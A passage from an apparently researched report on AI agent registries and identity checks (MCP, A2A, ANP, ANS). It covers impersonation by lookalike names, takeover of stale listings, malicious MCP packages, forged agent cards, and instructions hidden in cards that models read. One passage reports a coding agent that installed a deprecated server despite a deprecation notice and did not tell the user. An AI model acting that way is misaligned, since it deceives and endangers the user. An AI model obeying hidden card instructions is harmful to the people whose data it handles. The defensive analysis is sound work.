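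The other advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), concerns the login that automated GitHub jobs use. GitHub gives each job a signed token that identifies the account it works for. The token also has an *audience* field, which identifies the service that should accept it. Separate installations of the registry software all expected the same audience, so if a developer published to a dishonest registry, its operator could use the developer's token to get permission to publish to another registry under the developer's GitHub name.

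The developer in that case controlled the name, and the token was genuine. The fault was that the proof worked in more than one place. A registry should accept a proof only if the publisher made it for that registry.

### One lookalike name

Suppose a fraudster buys the domain fares-lisbon.example to attract the seller's customers. The fraudster puts a public key in the domain's DNS settings, logs in and can then publish names that begin with example.fares-lisbon/. The fraudster sets up a server at booking.fares-lisbon.example and publishes example.fares-lisbon/booking, with the title "Fares Booking" and the description "Book Lisbon flights at official fares".

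Every check correctly passes. The checks establish that whoever published the entry controls fares-lisbon.example and that the server's address is on that domain. They establish nothing about the ticket seller at fares.example, because no step involves that company. If a marketplace shows the title without the full name, users lose the only visible sign that the two domains differ.

The fraudster doesn't need a domain. They could open a GitHub account called fares-official, write their own package, add the marker and publish io.github.fares-official/booking. The marker would again be correct, since the fraudster did write the package.

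The registry's moderators might not remove such an entry either. When Model Context Protocol launched the registry, it gave impersonation of a legitimate service as an example of what the community could report. But the list of grounds for removal in *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* covers illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not impersonation. The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and protects servers that do the same thing as other servers. Moderators could treat outright theft of card details as illegal or as malware, but a working server that books real flights at a hidden mark-up under a confusing name would be much harder to remove.

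An undated Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ* describes a defence that the registry had implemented or planned to implement soon: automatic blocking of any name within a certain edit distance of an existing one. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Applied to the distinctive part of a name, it gives these results:

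| Proposed name | Distance from "fares" | What the name is |
|---|---|---|
| farez | 1 | A misspelling |
| cares | 1 | An innocent nursing service |
| fares-lisbon | 7 | The fraudster |

A limit of 1 stops the misspelling, but it also shuts out the nursing service and lets the fraudster in. Catching the fraudster would take a limit of 7, which would also block every name of seven characters or fewer, because all of them are within 7 edits of "fares". Edit distance is useful for spotting typing errors, but people who make up lookalike names more often add a plausible word, such as a city or "official", and only someone who knows the brand can judge that. It would be better to send close matches to a person for review than to block them outright.

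Capital letters cause a similar problem in registries that distinguish between upper and lower case. UpGuard, a security company, warns that an attacker could register "hubspot" beside the genuine "HubSpot". Domain names ignore case, so changing the capitals in hubspot.com doesn't create a separate domain that someone else could own. The danger is greater in marketplaces that let publishers enter any name they like.

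Attackers already use familiar names to spread harmful packages. PolicyLayer, which sells security tools for MCP, describes two incidents. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp secretly sent a copy of every email to an attacker's address, and it was downloaded 1,643 times before it was removed. In February 2026, the security company Socket disclosed a worm that used at least 19 packages with lookalike names. The worm installed a malicious MCP server in Claude Desktop, Cursor and other programs, where it collected passwords and keys. The official registry's ownership marker would not have stopped an attacker who wrote the package, who could have added the marker too.

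### A preview with tens of thousands of entries

The timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on 24 November, still shows no general release of the official registry, more than a year after the preview opened. Use of the protocol grew much faster, to more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in 30 days. Two people, from PulseMCP and Stacklok, lead the working group that runs the registry. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* of April 2026 lists the general release of the registry's programming interface as an idea without a target date. The charter also excludes ranking servers, or choosing between them for users, from the group's scope.

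The available counts of the registry come from outside the project. Lebedel paged through the public interface on 20 August 2026 and found just over 23,700 servers. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* gave 78,140 listings on 5 December, nearly all from the official registry. Lebedel counted each server once, at its latest version, while AgentMarketIndex removed duplicates by its own method and added a few entries from another source. These differences make it unsafe to conclude that the registry tripled in fifteen weeks.

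Either figure is far too large for a small volunteer group to check every brand by hand. But among the 24,806 listings for which AgentMarketIndex could measure installs, ten account for about 65% of the total. Fraudsters would most want to imitate those ten names. A registry that reviewed only names resembling its hundred most popular entries would protect a large share of installs with a small part of the work, but it would leave small businesses such as the ticket seller unprotected.

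Model Context Protocol leaves curation of this sort to downstream marketplaces, which differ widely. UpGuard counted 57 entries in GitHub's MCP registry, all from established providers, and more than 3,500 in Smithery, a community marketplace. In a sample of 847 Smithery servers, 8% had the badge for official vendors. UpGuard treats the other 92% as a large opening for impersonation, which is a fair warning, though most of these servers are probably hobby projects that never claimed to be official.

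### Other ways to decide who gets a name

A2A does not prescribe a registry. When the seller publishes its agent card on fares.example, the domain owner vouches for the agent, and the domain system and certificate authorities support that claim. Nobody needs permission to join. However, a traveller's program looking for flights to Lisbon without a particular seller's address depends on a catalogue, and A2A has no rule about whom a catalogue may list. Signing the card doesn't solve this, since the fraudster can sign its own card. None of the formal tests of A2A covered admission to a catalogue.

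The *Agent Name Service* (ANS) puts a gatekeeper in front of the registry. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed it as a single directory for agents that use A2A, MCP or the Agent Communication Protocol. Registration has four steps:

1. The agent submits its details with a certificate signing request, a standard message that contains its public key and a signature made with the private key.
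2. A *registration authority* checks the agent's identity and details against the registry's policies, by software or by human review.
3. The registration authority asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
4. The registry stores the certificate with the entry.

An agent has to apply again before its registration or certificate expires. The registration authority then checks that the agent still meets the policies, and obtains a new certificate for it. This makes ANS stricter than the official MCP Registry, whose DNS record can stay in place for years. The signing request proves that the applicant holds the key. The registration authority is also supposed to validate the legal entity behind the application, which would stop the fraudster at fares-lisbon.example if done well, but the draft doesn't specify how to do it.

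A full ANS name looks like this:

Protocol://AgentID.agentCapability.Provider.vVersion.Extension

The extension is optional. Huang and colleagues' example is `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. "AcmeCorp" is a plain word rather than a domain, so a client can't use the domain system to check which AcmeCorp is meant. The draft recommends registering these parts with a central authority to prevent collisions, as companies do with internet domains, but this is only a SHOULD, so an ANS registry could give "AcmeCorp" to anyone and still conform.

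The draft also contains errors that would cause problems for implementers. It requires three-part version numbers, but its example has only two parts. It defines the parts of the name as plain strings and separates them with dots, so the name would be ambiguous if a provider used its domain, fares.example, which itself contains a dot. The sample registration form requires a certificate, which a new applicant doesn't have until the third step, and has no field for the signing request.

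Huang and colleagues submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, as an independent and experimental document. Internet-Drafts are not standards and expire within six months, and this version expired in November 2025. In the paper version, they support the design with a threat analysis, which examines possible attacks without carrying them out. They do not mention in the abstract any trial in which impostors tried to register. A working ANS would reduce openness, because a hobbyist with a useful agent would have to satisfy a registration authority, and whoever appoints that authority decides who can be found.

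A month earlier, three of the same researchers had proposed a stricter system for use inside one company. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines *tool squatting* as the deceptive registration or representation of a tool to mislead agents. In their system, only an administrator can register a tool or an agent, after a security review, approval by two people or an automated check. The registry also gives each tool a trust score based on its software version, known vulnerabilities and maintenance. The score would help a company avoid neglected software, but a fraudulent tool could still score well if its software were kept up to date.

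An administrator who knows the company's suppliers can see that fares-lisbon.example isn't one of them, which no DNS record can show. But attackers then have a reason to corrupt the administrator. In one of Narajala and colleagues' examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner called SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, gives it access to every code repository and uses it to insert backdoors. Requiring two people to approve each registration would make this harder, as long as the second person actually checks it. Narajala and colleagues describe a proof of concept, but they base their claim that the system prevents squatting on its design principles. They also leave attacks through A2A for later work.

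Microsoft Entra Agent ID takes a similar approach, using a directory that many companies already have. It gives agents identities in Microsoft's Entra directory, alongside the company's employees and applications, so the company vouches for its own agents and its administrators control what those agents can access. This suits a travel department that wants to know which of its agents are running. It is less useful to a stranger, because the fraudster can also open a directory and give its agent a valid identity there, which shows only that the fraudster's company recognises the agent.

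AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, and NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spread the directory over many operators. In AGNTCY's directory, a record's identifier comes from a hash of its content, so a reader can detect any change to the record but not whether it was fraudulent to begin with. A signature can show who published it. NANDA keeps its index small by pointing from an agent's identifier to a signed document of facts about the agent, and outside issuers can vouch for individual facts. Both designs avoid a single gatekeeper, but they leave readers to decide which signers and issuers to trust.

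| Design | Who vouches | Check before listing | Cost in openness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | GitHub or the domain system | Control of the name, usually a match with the package or address | Low; public servers only | In use; two published flaws in its checks |
| A2A card on own domain | The domain owner | None by A2A | None, but clients must know the domain | Formal tests that omit catalogues |
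| Agent Name Service | Registration and certificate authorities | Key, identity, legal entity | Applicants need approval | Threat analysis |
| Tool-squatting registry | The company's administrators | Security review or two-person approval | Closed to outsiders | Proof of concept; protection argued from design |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company that owns the directory | That company's own rules | Closed to outsiders | Commercial product |
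| AGNTCY | The record's signer | Integrity of the record; signature if present | Low; readers choose whom to trust | Published design and code |
| NANDA | The agent's owner and outside issuers | Signatures on the facts | Low; readers choose whom to trust | Published design and code |

For a public directory, the most practical combination seems to be domain-based names for everyone and human review for the few names that many people rely on. Inside a company, administrator approval is better because the list is short and the administrators know whom they deal with. ANS's renewal rule would be worth copying in either setting.

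### When two registries give away the same name

Most registries won't list the same name twice, but this protects clients only if they use a single registry. Suppose the seller has published example.fares/booking in the official MCP Registry. A new marketplace then lets publishers register any name that isn't already taken there, and the fraudster registers example.fares/booking. Each registry lists the name once, but under a different owner.

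The marketplace can list the fraudster without violating the interface description that Model Context Protocol publishes. Other registries can implement this interface so that one program can search them all. It specifies the format of a search and what the search returns. Only the official registry's own publishing requirements oblige publishers to prove control of a namespace. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, this is a design gap, not a protocol violation.

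The travel agent searches both registries and receives two entries with the same name, so it needs a way to choose between them. In the payment experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, when the client took the first match, the order of the list always determined the choice. If the travel agent searches only the marketplace, it doesn't detect the conflict. It sends the booking and the traveller's card details to the fraudster, who didn't need to steal a key or forge a signature.

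Uniqueness inside each registry gives no guarantee about *owner_A(n)* and *owner_B(n)*, the parties to which registries A and B give the name *n*. A guarantee needs a fact outside both registries that each of them must check:

owner_R(n) = the party that controls domain(n), for every registry R

If A and B both follow this rule and check at about the same time, they will reach the same result. ANP gets much of this benefit from its web-based DIDs, which contain the owner's domain, although two agents can still display the same friendly name beside their DIDs. ANS lacks this benefit because a name like "AcmeCorp" doesn't refer to any outside fact, and ANS only recommends the central authority that would settle conflicts.

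MCP's maintainers could close the gap by adding two mandatory rules to the shared interface description. A registry MUST NOT list a domain-based name unless it has checked control of the domain or copied the entry from a registry that did. Each entry MUST also record which registry made the check and when, so that a client can reject an old check or one from a registry it doesn't know. The marketplace would have little work to do, since a DNS lookup and one signature check are enough. Private registries would need an exception, because the domain system can't confirm a name like mcp.acme-corp.internal. Giving those names a reserved prefix that public registries refuse would keep them out of public listings. Under these rules, the fraudster would lose example.fares/booking but keep example.fares-lisbon/booking, because it controls the domain behind that name.

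## Keeping a registry entry true after publication

When a registry checks that the ticket seller controls fares.example, it learns who controlled the name on that day. An entry is true at a later time *t* only if

owner recorded in the entry = party in control of the name at *t*

The recorded owner stays the same after publication, but control can change even without an attack. A seller may let its domain lapse, and a stranger may buy it. A developer may rename or delete a GitHub account, which lets somebody else take the old name. A package may pass to a new maintainer, or its original maintainer may add malicious code. Someone who steals a maintainer's token can change the software without changing the registry entry. Even if the registry corrects its entry, marketplaces that copied the old one may still show it.

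### 67,057 listings in six registries

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, measured how many listings a stranger could take over. They selected five MCP registries from a directory of 27. All five were large, displayed all their servers and accepted public submissions. Four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly link to code kept elsewhere, while the fifth, Smithery, hosts files itself. The study also included npm, a package library. The official MCP Registry had not yet opened.

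Between late June and early July 2025, Li and Gao's software read each index and followed every listing's link. Smithery supplied its data through an API. npm has no category for MCP servers, so they took the packages with "mcp" in their names and kept those that depend on an MCP SDK. This gave 67,057 listings, of which 52,539 were in the four indexes. Some links led to the same repository, so the number of distinct servers is smaller.

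GitHub hosted 99% of the servers in the indexes, so the safety of nearly every listing depended on who held a GitHub account name. Li and Gao found two ways a stranger could acquire such a name.

Some developers had deleted both their server and their GitHub account. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, and whoever registers it next can create a repository at the old address. The registry never removed these developers' listings, so they would then lead to the new account holder's code.

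Other developers had only renamed their accounts. GitHub forwards the old links to the new address, so users notice nothing, but anyone can claim the old name. If someone claims it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, GitHub stops forwarding and the old link leads to the new repository.

| Registry | Dead links | Empty repositories | No README file | Deleted accounts open to takeover | Renamed accounts open to takeover |
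|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 0.07% | 1.04% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 0% | 0.29% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 4.25% | 10.11% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 0.04% | 1.73% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,379 links | | | 212 | 304 |

(The paper's text gives 6.84% as the highest share of dead links, slightly more than its table.)

A registry that only tests for dead links would miss every renamed account, because the old link still forwards to the new account. MCP Store had hardly any dead links but the most listings exposed by renaming. In 139 of the 304 cases, the developer had also listed a server with the same name under the new account, so users could find a sound entry and a vulnerable one together.

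The two columns add up to 516 openings, about 1% of the listings in the four indexes. Li and Gao claimed none of the names and report no hijacking. Their count may be slightly high, because they treated every missing account as available, including any still within GitHub's 90 days. It also doesn't show how many people used these servers.

Leaked credentials were rarer. On mcp.so, developers could post an example configuration, and the site's GitHub template had a field for an access token, where some developers pasted their own. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five of them still worked in July 2025. Such a token could let a reader of the page change the owner's public repositories, and a check of the account's ownership would still pass.

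On npm, the study found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are presumably honest, but a user whose usual package disappears has little evidence for telling a successor from an impostor.

Li and Gao reported their findings to the registries but describe the outcome only for mcp.so, which did not reply. When they collected its configurations again, they found only one token, which had expired. That is an improvement, although deleting a token from a web page doesn't disable copies people have already made. Li and Gao don't mention any registry repairing the 516 listings.

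MCPInspect is a program that tests a server's link and account before a user installs it, then searches the code and tool descriptions. It flagged 833 servers with exploitable code and 18 with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations of attacks. In a sample of 41 flagged servers from mcp.so, four were false alarms.

Remote servers depend on domains instead. A researcher at OX Security, which sells security software, examined 15,465 servers in five registries for *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026). The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, 2.3% of which no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for a few dollars a year. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, possibly with access tokens attached.

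### Two listings that turned malicious

The postmark-mcp package, which copied users' emails to an attacker, was harmless at first. Postmark, the email company whose name it used, says the attacker published fifteen clean versions before adding the backdoor in version 1.0.16. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes the package as a copy of a legitimate GitHub project with one line added. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the backdoored version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions came out within about two days, so they were poor evidence of a reliable maintainer.

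*MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the bad release. The package had 1,643 downloads before removal, but that figure includes any downloads of the clean versions, so it is not a count of victims. The same person controlled the package throughout, so a registry that rechecked its ownership every hour would not have detected the problem.

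A more recent attack also bypassed the publisher's account. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent and runs a marketplace for its extensions. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026. The copy reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to open lasting remote access to their computers but usually failed because of the attacker's errors and a lack of administrator rights. Cursor removed the copy upon detection, then shut down the marketplace, changed its keys and rebuilt it.

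Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the intruder later used a credential from Cursor's internal data to place the copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. The target was an extension marketplace, but the same attack would work on an agent registry. The name still belonged to Anthropic, and only the file served under it had changed. The editor could have refused the file by requiring a valid signature from Anthropic.

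Signs of activity are a poor substitute for these checks. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported on a group that posted fake MCP servers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. Apiiro, the security firm that investigated, found that a bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 code changes in the group's projects. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects, 1,222 looked like part of a batch made for the purpose. One of the projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. A directory that ranked servers by recent work and popularity would have promoted the fake servers.

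### Checking for the same owner

To tell whether the same party still controls a domain, a registry has to compare the result of each new ownership check with an earlier one. Repeating the original check alone can miss a change of owner. If fares.example lapses, a weekly check can fail while nobody owns the domain, but it passes again once a stranger has bought the domain and added a new key.

For GitHub names this is fairly easy. Each account has a permanent number that stays the same when the name changes, so a registry can store the number at publication and compare it later. GitHub waits 90 days before releasing a deleted account's name, so a registry that checks every account at least that often will notice a deletion before a stranger can take the name. There is no waiting period after a rename, so whenever a link forwards to a new address, the registry should confirm the account number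 and replace the old link at once.

Domains are harder because they have no permanent owner number. The registry could require the seller to sign any new key with the old private key. But a seller might lose its key by accident and need another way to recover its entry, such as a waiting period during which the registry writes to the seller's previous contacts. In the meantime, the registry could keep the existing entry up with a warning and refuse new versions.

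The official MCP Registry has no announced plan for any of this. Model Context Protocol's charter for the registry makes the working group responsible for namespace ownership, moderation tools and community reports. Its list of active work in April 2026 includes monitoring whether the registry is online, but not checking whether publishers still control their names.

### Pinned versions and hashes

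A user can limit the damage from a bad update by *pinning*, or telling the client to run one exact version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor. Li and Gao point out that a common way of launching servers instead fetches the publisher's most recent release when the configuration specifies "latest".

However, a server's version number identifies only its own code, not the packages it depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes tests by James Lagermann at Corelight, a network security company. One MCP server, pinned to a fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption. The launcher ignored the project's *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and fetched new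 packages whenever it rebuilt the server. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could cause the same drift.

Lagermann's team then installed five servers once from their lock files and turned off automatic updates. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed. But a frozen server misses security fixes. On the day the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer who maintains one small server.

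Pinning doesn't work for a remote server, because its owner can change the program at any time. The OX Security researcher adds that such a server may run different code from its public repository. A client can at least store a hash of the server's tool descriptions and ask the user before accepting new ones. The four clients Li and Gao tested accepted changed descriptions without this check.

### Deleted entries and their copies

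In the official MCP Registry, an entry's data generally stays fixed after publication, apart from a status field. Registry code mirrored by GitCode lets this field be set to "active", "deprecated" or "deleted" for one version of a server or all of them, with an optional message of up to 500 characters. When moderators remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" but normally leave the entry readable. They erase or overwrite the data only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful.

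Keeping a deleted entry visible, with a status field that marks it as deleted, is a better design than removing it from the list. A member of the team behind two Microsoft package directories raised the problem with removal in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion among the registry's developers. If a malicious entry vanished from the list, marketplaces that had already copied it would have no signal to remove their copies. With a status field, they can request everything that has changed since their last visit and see the deletion.

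Whether they act on it is up to them. Model Context Protocol's *registry aggregators* guide expects other directories to collect changes about once an hour. It recommends that they keep each status up to date and says they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. A directory can therefore ignore a deletion altogether. Even if each directory obeys, the delays add up along a chain of copies:

longest delay = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ

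Here *p* is the time between a copy's checks of the copy before it. If a marketplace checks the registry every hour, a company's private directory checks the marketplace once a day, and the travel agent refreshes its list once a week, a malicious server could stay on that list for 193 hours after its deletion. Checking the registry every minute would save only about one of those hours. The travel agent would do far better to look up a server's status each time before starting it.

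The three values also don't include "suspended". Moderators who receive a credible report about the booking agent may need a day to investigate, and with this status they could tell clients to stop using the agent for now without declaring it malicious. "Deleted" is too vague for this purpose because, according to Model Context Protocol's guide, it "typically" indicates a breach of the rules, and the reason is optional.

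The Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy does not allow for removing a server over security vulnerabilities or poor quality. The policy sets no deadline for acting on a report, and a publisher who disagrees with a removal can appeal by opening an issue in the registry's GitHub project. Impersonation is not among the listed grounds for removal, but Model Context Protocol's terms of service forbid listings that falsely imply a link with somebody else. The fraudster's "official fares" entry would break those terms, so the moderators could remove it if they choose to.

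Model Context Protocol also leaves security scanning to package registries and downstream marketplaces. This makes sense for a package on npm, where one scan can protect every directory that links to it. Remote servers have no package to scan, so only the marketplaces can examine them, and they can't see the running code. The fake cryptocurrency servers escaped package scanners because users copied them straight from GitHub.

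Even when a registry correctly marks a server as deprecated, an agent may still install it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Glow Labs study of sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have recalled the old name from its model's training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow Labs chose only sessions with this problem, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. But old packages of this kind are still in wide use: by Glow Labs' count, npm has served over 17.3 million downloads of deprecated ones since July 2025. If a server has been deleted or suspended, the client program should block its installation rather than leave the choice to the model.

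Registries also have to decide who may use a name after a takedown. Open VSX, a public registry of code editor extensions, had blocked three names that attackers used to impersonate other publishers. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the registry unblocked them in August 2026 because the real publishers wanted to claim them. It is better to reserve a blocked name for its rightful owner, since a name given to the first applicant could go to another impostor and a permanent block would keep the real publisher from using it. The registry should also attach the warning to the malicious versions, so that clients don't later reject the genuine extension.

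A public log would help the seller notice changes that it did not make. Each time the registry adds or alters an entry, it would append a record with the name, the time, the change and the account that authorised it. A hash can link each record to the one before:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If the operator alters an old record, every hash after it changes, and anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the change. The log doesn't stop a thief from publishing in the seller's name, but the seller's own software can watch it for new records under example.fares/ and raise an alarm within minutes.

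### OpenAgenet

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, November 2026) combines many of these measures in one design. Each agent, tool or MCP server has its own DID. A *registrar* checks that the applicant controls the DID and passes the application to a central *root platform*, which checks it again and issues a signed proof of publication. *Discovery nodes*, which answer searches, receive copies of entries from the root platform. An update under the same DID needs fresh authorisation, and the design treats continuity of control as a separate security question. An entry can also be suspended and later restored.

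The most useful part for stale entries is the handling of copies. Xu separates the source of a fact from the records derived from it. Publications have sequence numbers, so a discovery node can detect that it has missed one, and the design includes rules for deciding when a node's data has expired. An answer about an agent's status can then carry its source, its time and its freshness, and the travel agent can apply a simple test:

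accept only if status = "active" and time now − time of status ≤ limit

For example, suppose the root platform suspends the booking agent at 14:00, but a discovery node last updated its copy at 13:40 and then lost its connection. At 14:05 the node still lists the agent as "active", a status that is 25 minutes old. A travel agent that only accepts statuses up to ten minutes old would refuse to book, while one that saw only the word "active" would send the traveller's card details. However, if the root platform is unreachable for more than ten minutes, the travel agent with the limit can't use any other agent. A program that only reads timetables could reasonably accept a status that is a day old.

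An up-to-date status can also be wrong. If the root platform wrongly approves the fraudster's entry, every discovery node will promptly repeat the mistake. Xu describes the design as an evolving reference architecture, not a finished standard. Coordination between several root platforms, use across many organisations and full tests on a live network all still need work. So far, OpenAgenet is better evidence of what a registry should return than of how well such a system would keep out impostors.

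## Verifying an agent before giving it work

Even when a registry entry is accurate and up to date, the travel agent still has to find out who is at the listed address and whether they can do the job. It should do this before it sends anyone's passport number there. The work divides into six checks:

1. Fetch the agent's identity record, such as an A2A agent card or the document behind a DID.
2. Check the signature on the record.
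3. Decide whether to trust the key that made the signature.
4. Match the name to the address, so that the work goes to the party the record names.
5. Check that the record and the key are still in force.
6. Judge the skills the agent claims to have.

Ordinary code should finish the first five checks before a language model reads any of the record. Many clients put an agent card's descriptions and sample prompts straight into the model's context, and Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, warns that an attacker can hide instructions in them. A valid signature doesn't make the text harmless, but running the checks first keeps the model from reading any card that fails them.

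None of the three protocols in the table requires all six checks. The A2A column follows version 1.0 (March 2026) of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The ANP column follows the rules that Zheng and colleagues extracted in June, and the MCP column follows the July 2026 revision.

| Check | A2A | ANP | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the record | Mandatory for the server to publish a card | Mandatory, as part of checking the DID | Optional: registry entry or `server/discover` |
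| Check the signature | Signing optional, verifying recommended | Mandatory to verify identity through the DID | Undefined |
| Trust the key | A store of trusted keys is optional | The DID determines the key; trust in its owner is undefined | Undefined |
| Match name to address | Checking the TLS certificate is recommended; comparing it with the provider's name is undefined | Follows from a web-based DID | Undefined, though the official registry checks domain-based names |
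| Check status | Mandatory to refuse expired or revoked keys; how to learn of revocation is undefined | Revocation is a gap | Optional: the registry's status field |
| Judge the skills | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

MCP has little in its column because it has no signed identity record for a server. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes direct discovery, in which the client gets its information from the same server it is trying to check. A client that wants outside evidence has to get it from a registry.

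### How A2A signs a card

An agent card is a JSON file, a text file made up of named fields. Two programs can write the same card with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature on one version would then fail on the other. The signer therefore puts the card into a standard form first. It removes the `signatures` field, leaves out certain fields that hold only default values, sorts the rest by name and deletes unnecessary spaces. The specification's short example comes out like this:

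`{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]}`

The signer then writes a header that names the signing algorithm and gives the key an identifier, called `kid`. The header may also include `jku`, a web address from which anyone can download the public key. The signature covers both parts:

signature = Sign(private key, encode(header) + "." + encode(standard card))

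Changing the agent's address, its login requirements or even one skill would invalidate this signature. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker who substitutes a card could redirect requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or add skills that the real agent lacks. A2A also allows a second header that the signature doesn't cover. A client shouldn't take a key's address from that header, since anybody can edit it.

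In the specification's list of verification steps, the client removes properties with default values. But under the more detailed rules, an optional field stays if the owner set it explicitly, even to its default, which is why the example keeps `"streaming":false`. A programmer who follows only the short list would delete that field, compute a different text and reject a genuine card. Rejecting a genuine card is safer than accepting a forged one, but a company whose real partners keep failing the check will probably switch it off.

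In AG2, developers have to turn on card signing and verification separately. A2A itself requires neither. Servers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A client that always followed this recommendation would have to refuse every unsigned card, even though A2A permits them.

Such strictness could exclude many providers. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that publish a card, and only 258 of them conform to version 1.0.0. The directory's totals don't show how many providers sign their cards, but most probably don't follow the signing rules correctly, since 163 haven't got the basic format right.

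### A key that the card itself supplies

To run Verify, the travel agent needs the signer's public key. Under the specification, it can either download the key using `kid` and `jku` or take it from a store of keys it already trusts, but the two methods give very different protection.

Suppose the fraudster copies the ticket seller's card and changes only the address, so that bookings go to booking.fares-lisbon.example. The card still names the seller as its provider and fares.example as the seller's website. The copy needs a new signature, so the fraudster signs it with their own key and sets `jku` to a file on fares-lisbon.example. A marketplace passes the card to the travel agent, which downloads the fraudster's key from the `jku` address and runs Verify, and the signature passes.

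A valid signature on an agent's card shows only that the signer controls the key the card points to. A fraudster can pass this check by signing a card with their own key. Downloading the key over HTTPS doesn't help, because HTTPS protects the download but the fraudster chose the address. The A2A specification says a signature lets clients verify that a card comes from the claimed provider, but this is true only if the client has some other reason to connect the key with that provider. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap in A2A's key-trust rules as one of eleven flaws in the protocol.

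A client could require the provider's website, the agent's address and the key to share a domain, but it would then turn away honest sellers that run their software on a cloud provider's domain. The specification's own sample card would also fail this check, though its domains are placeholders. Its provider is at www.examplegeoservices.com, its agent at georoute-agent.example.com and its key at example.com.

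It is more useful to control where the key comes from:

| Source of the key | What a valid signature shows | What the fraudster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any address given in the card | Nobody has changed the card since its author signed it | Any key pair |
| The domain the client meant to deal with | Someone in control of that domain signed the card | Control of fares.example |
| A store the client's owner filled in advance | A provider on the owner's list signed the card | The seller's private key |

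If the travel agent downloads the card directly from fares.example, a signature under a key from the same domain adds little, because an intruder who can replace the card there can probably replace the key file too. The signature is more useful when the card comes through a marketplace, because the travel agent can check the card against the seller's domain without trusting the marketplace.

A client should compare the keys themselves with those in its store, not just their identifiers, because the fraudster can also give a key the identifier "key-1". A2A lets a card carry several signatures while its owner changes keys. The client then has to find a signature that is valid under a trusted key, since the fraudster can always add one that is valid under another key.

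Developers can easily end up with the weakest arrangement. A2A's official Python kit leaves them to supply the function that finds the key. Ghumare calls this function `jwks_lookup` in the guide's sample code and writes that a production verifier fetches the key from the `jku` address. Ghumare adds that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key, but a programmer who copies the code may miss this advice.

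A store of trusted keys also can't help when a client first meets a seller, because the new seller isn't in it yet. Lotfi and colleagues assume that everybody has turned on every optional safeguard, which in A2A includes a trusted key store. On that assumption, the key-trust gap should remain only for providers the client doesn't know. The gap is much wider in ordinary use, because few clients are likely to keep such a store.

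A2A also doesn't require a date in the signed header, so a card from last year still verifies if its key is still in use. A careless marketplace could hand out an old card whose address is on a domain the seller has since given up. Before sending anything valuable, the travel agent should fetch the current card from fares.example and compare the two.

### ANP starts from the identifier

With ANP, the identifier determines where the key must be. The travel agent converts `did:wba:fares.example:booking` into a web address on fares.example and takes the key from the document there. The fraudster can't redirect this lookup by editing a card. To use a different key, the fraudster has to use a different identifier, and the travel agent can see the difference.

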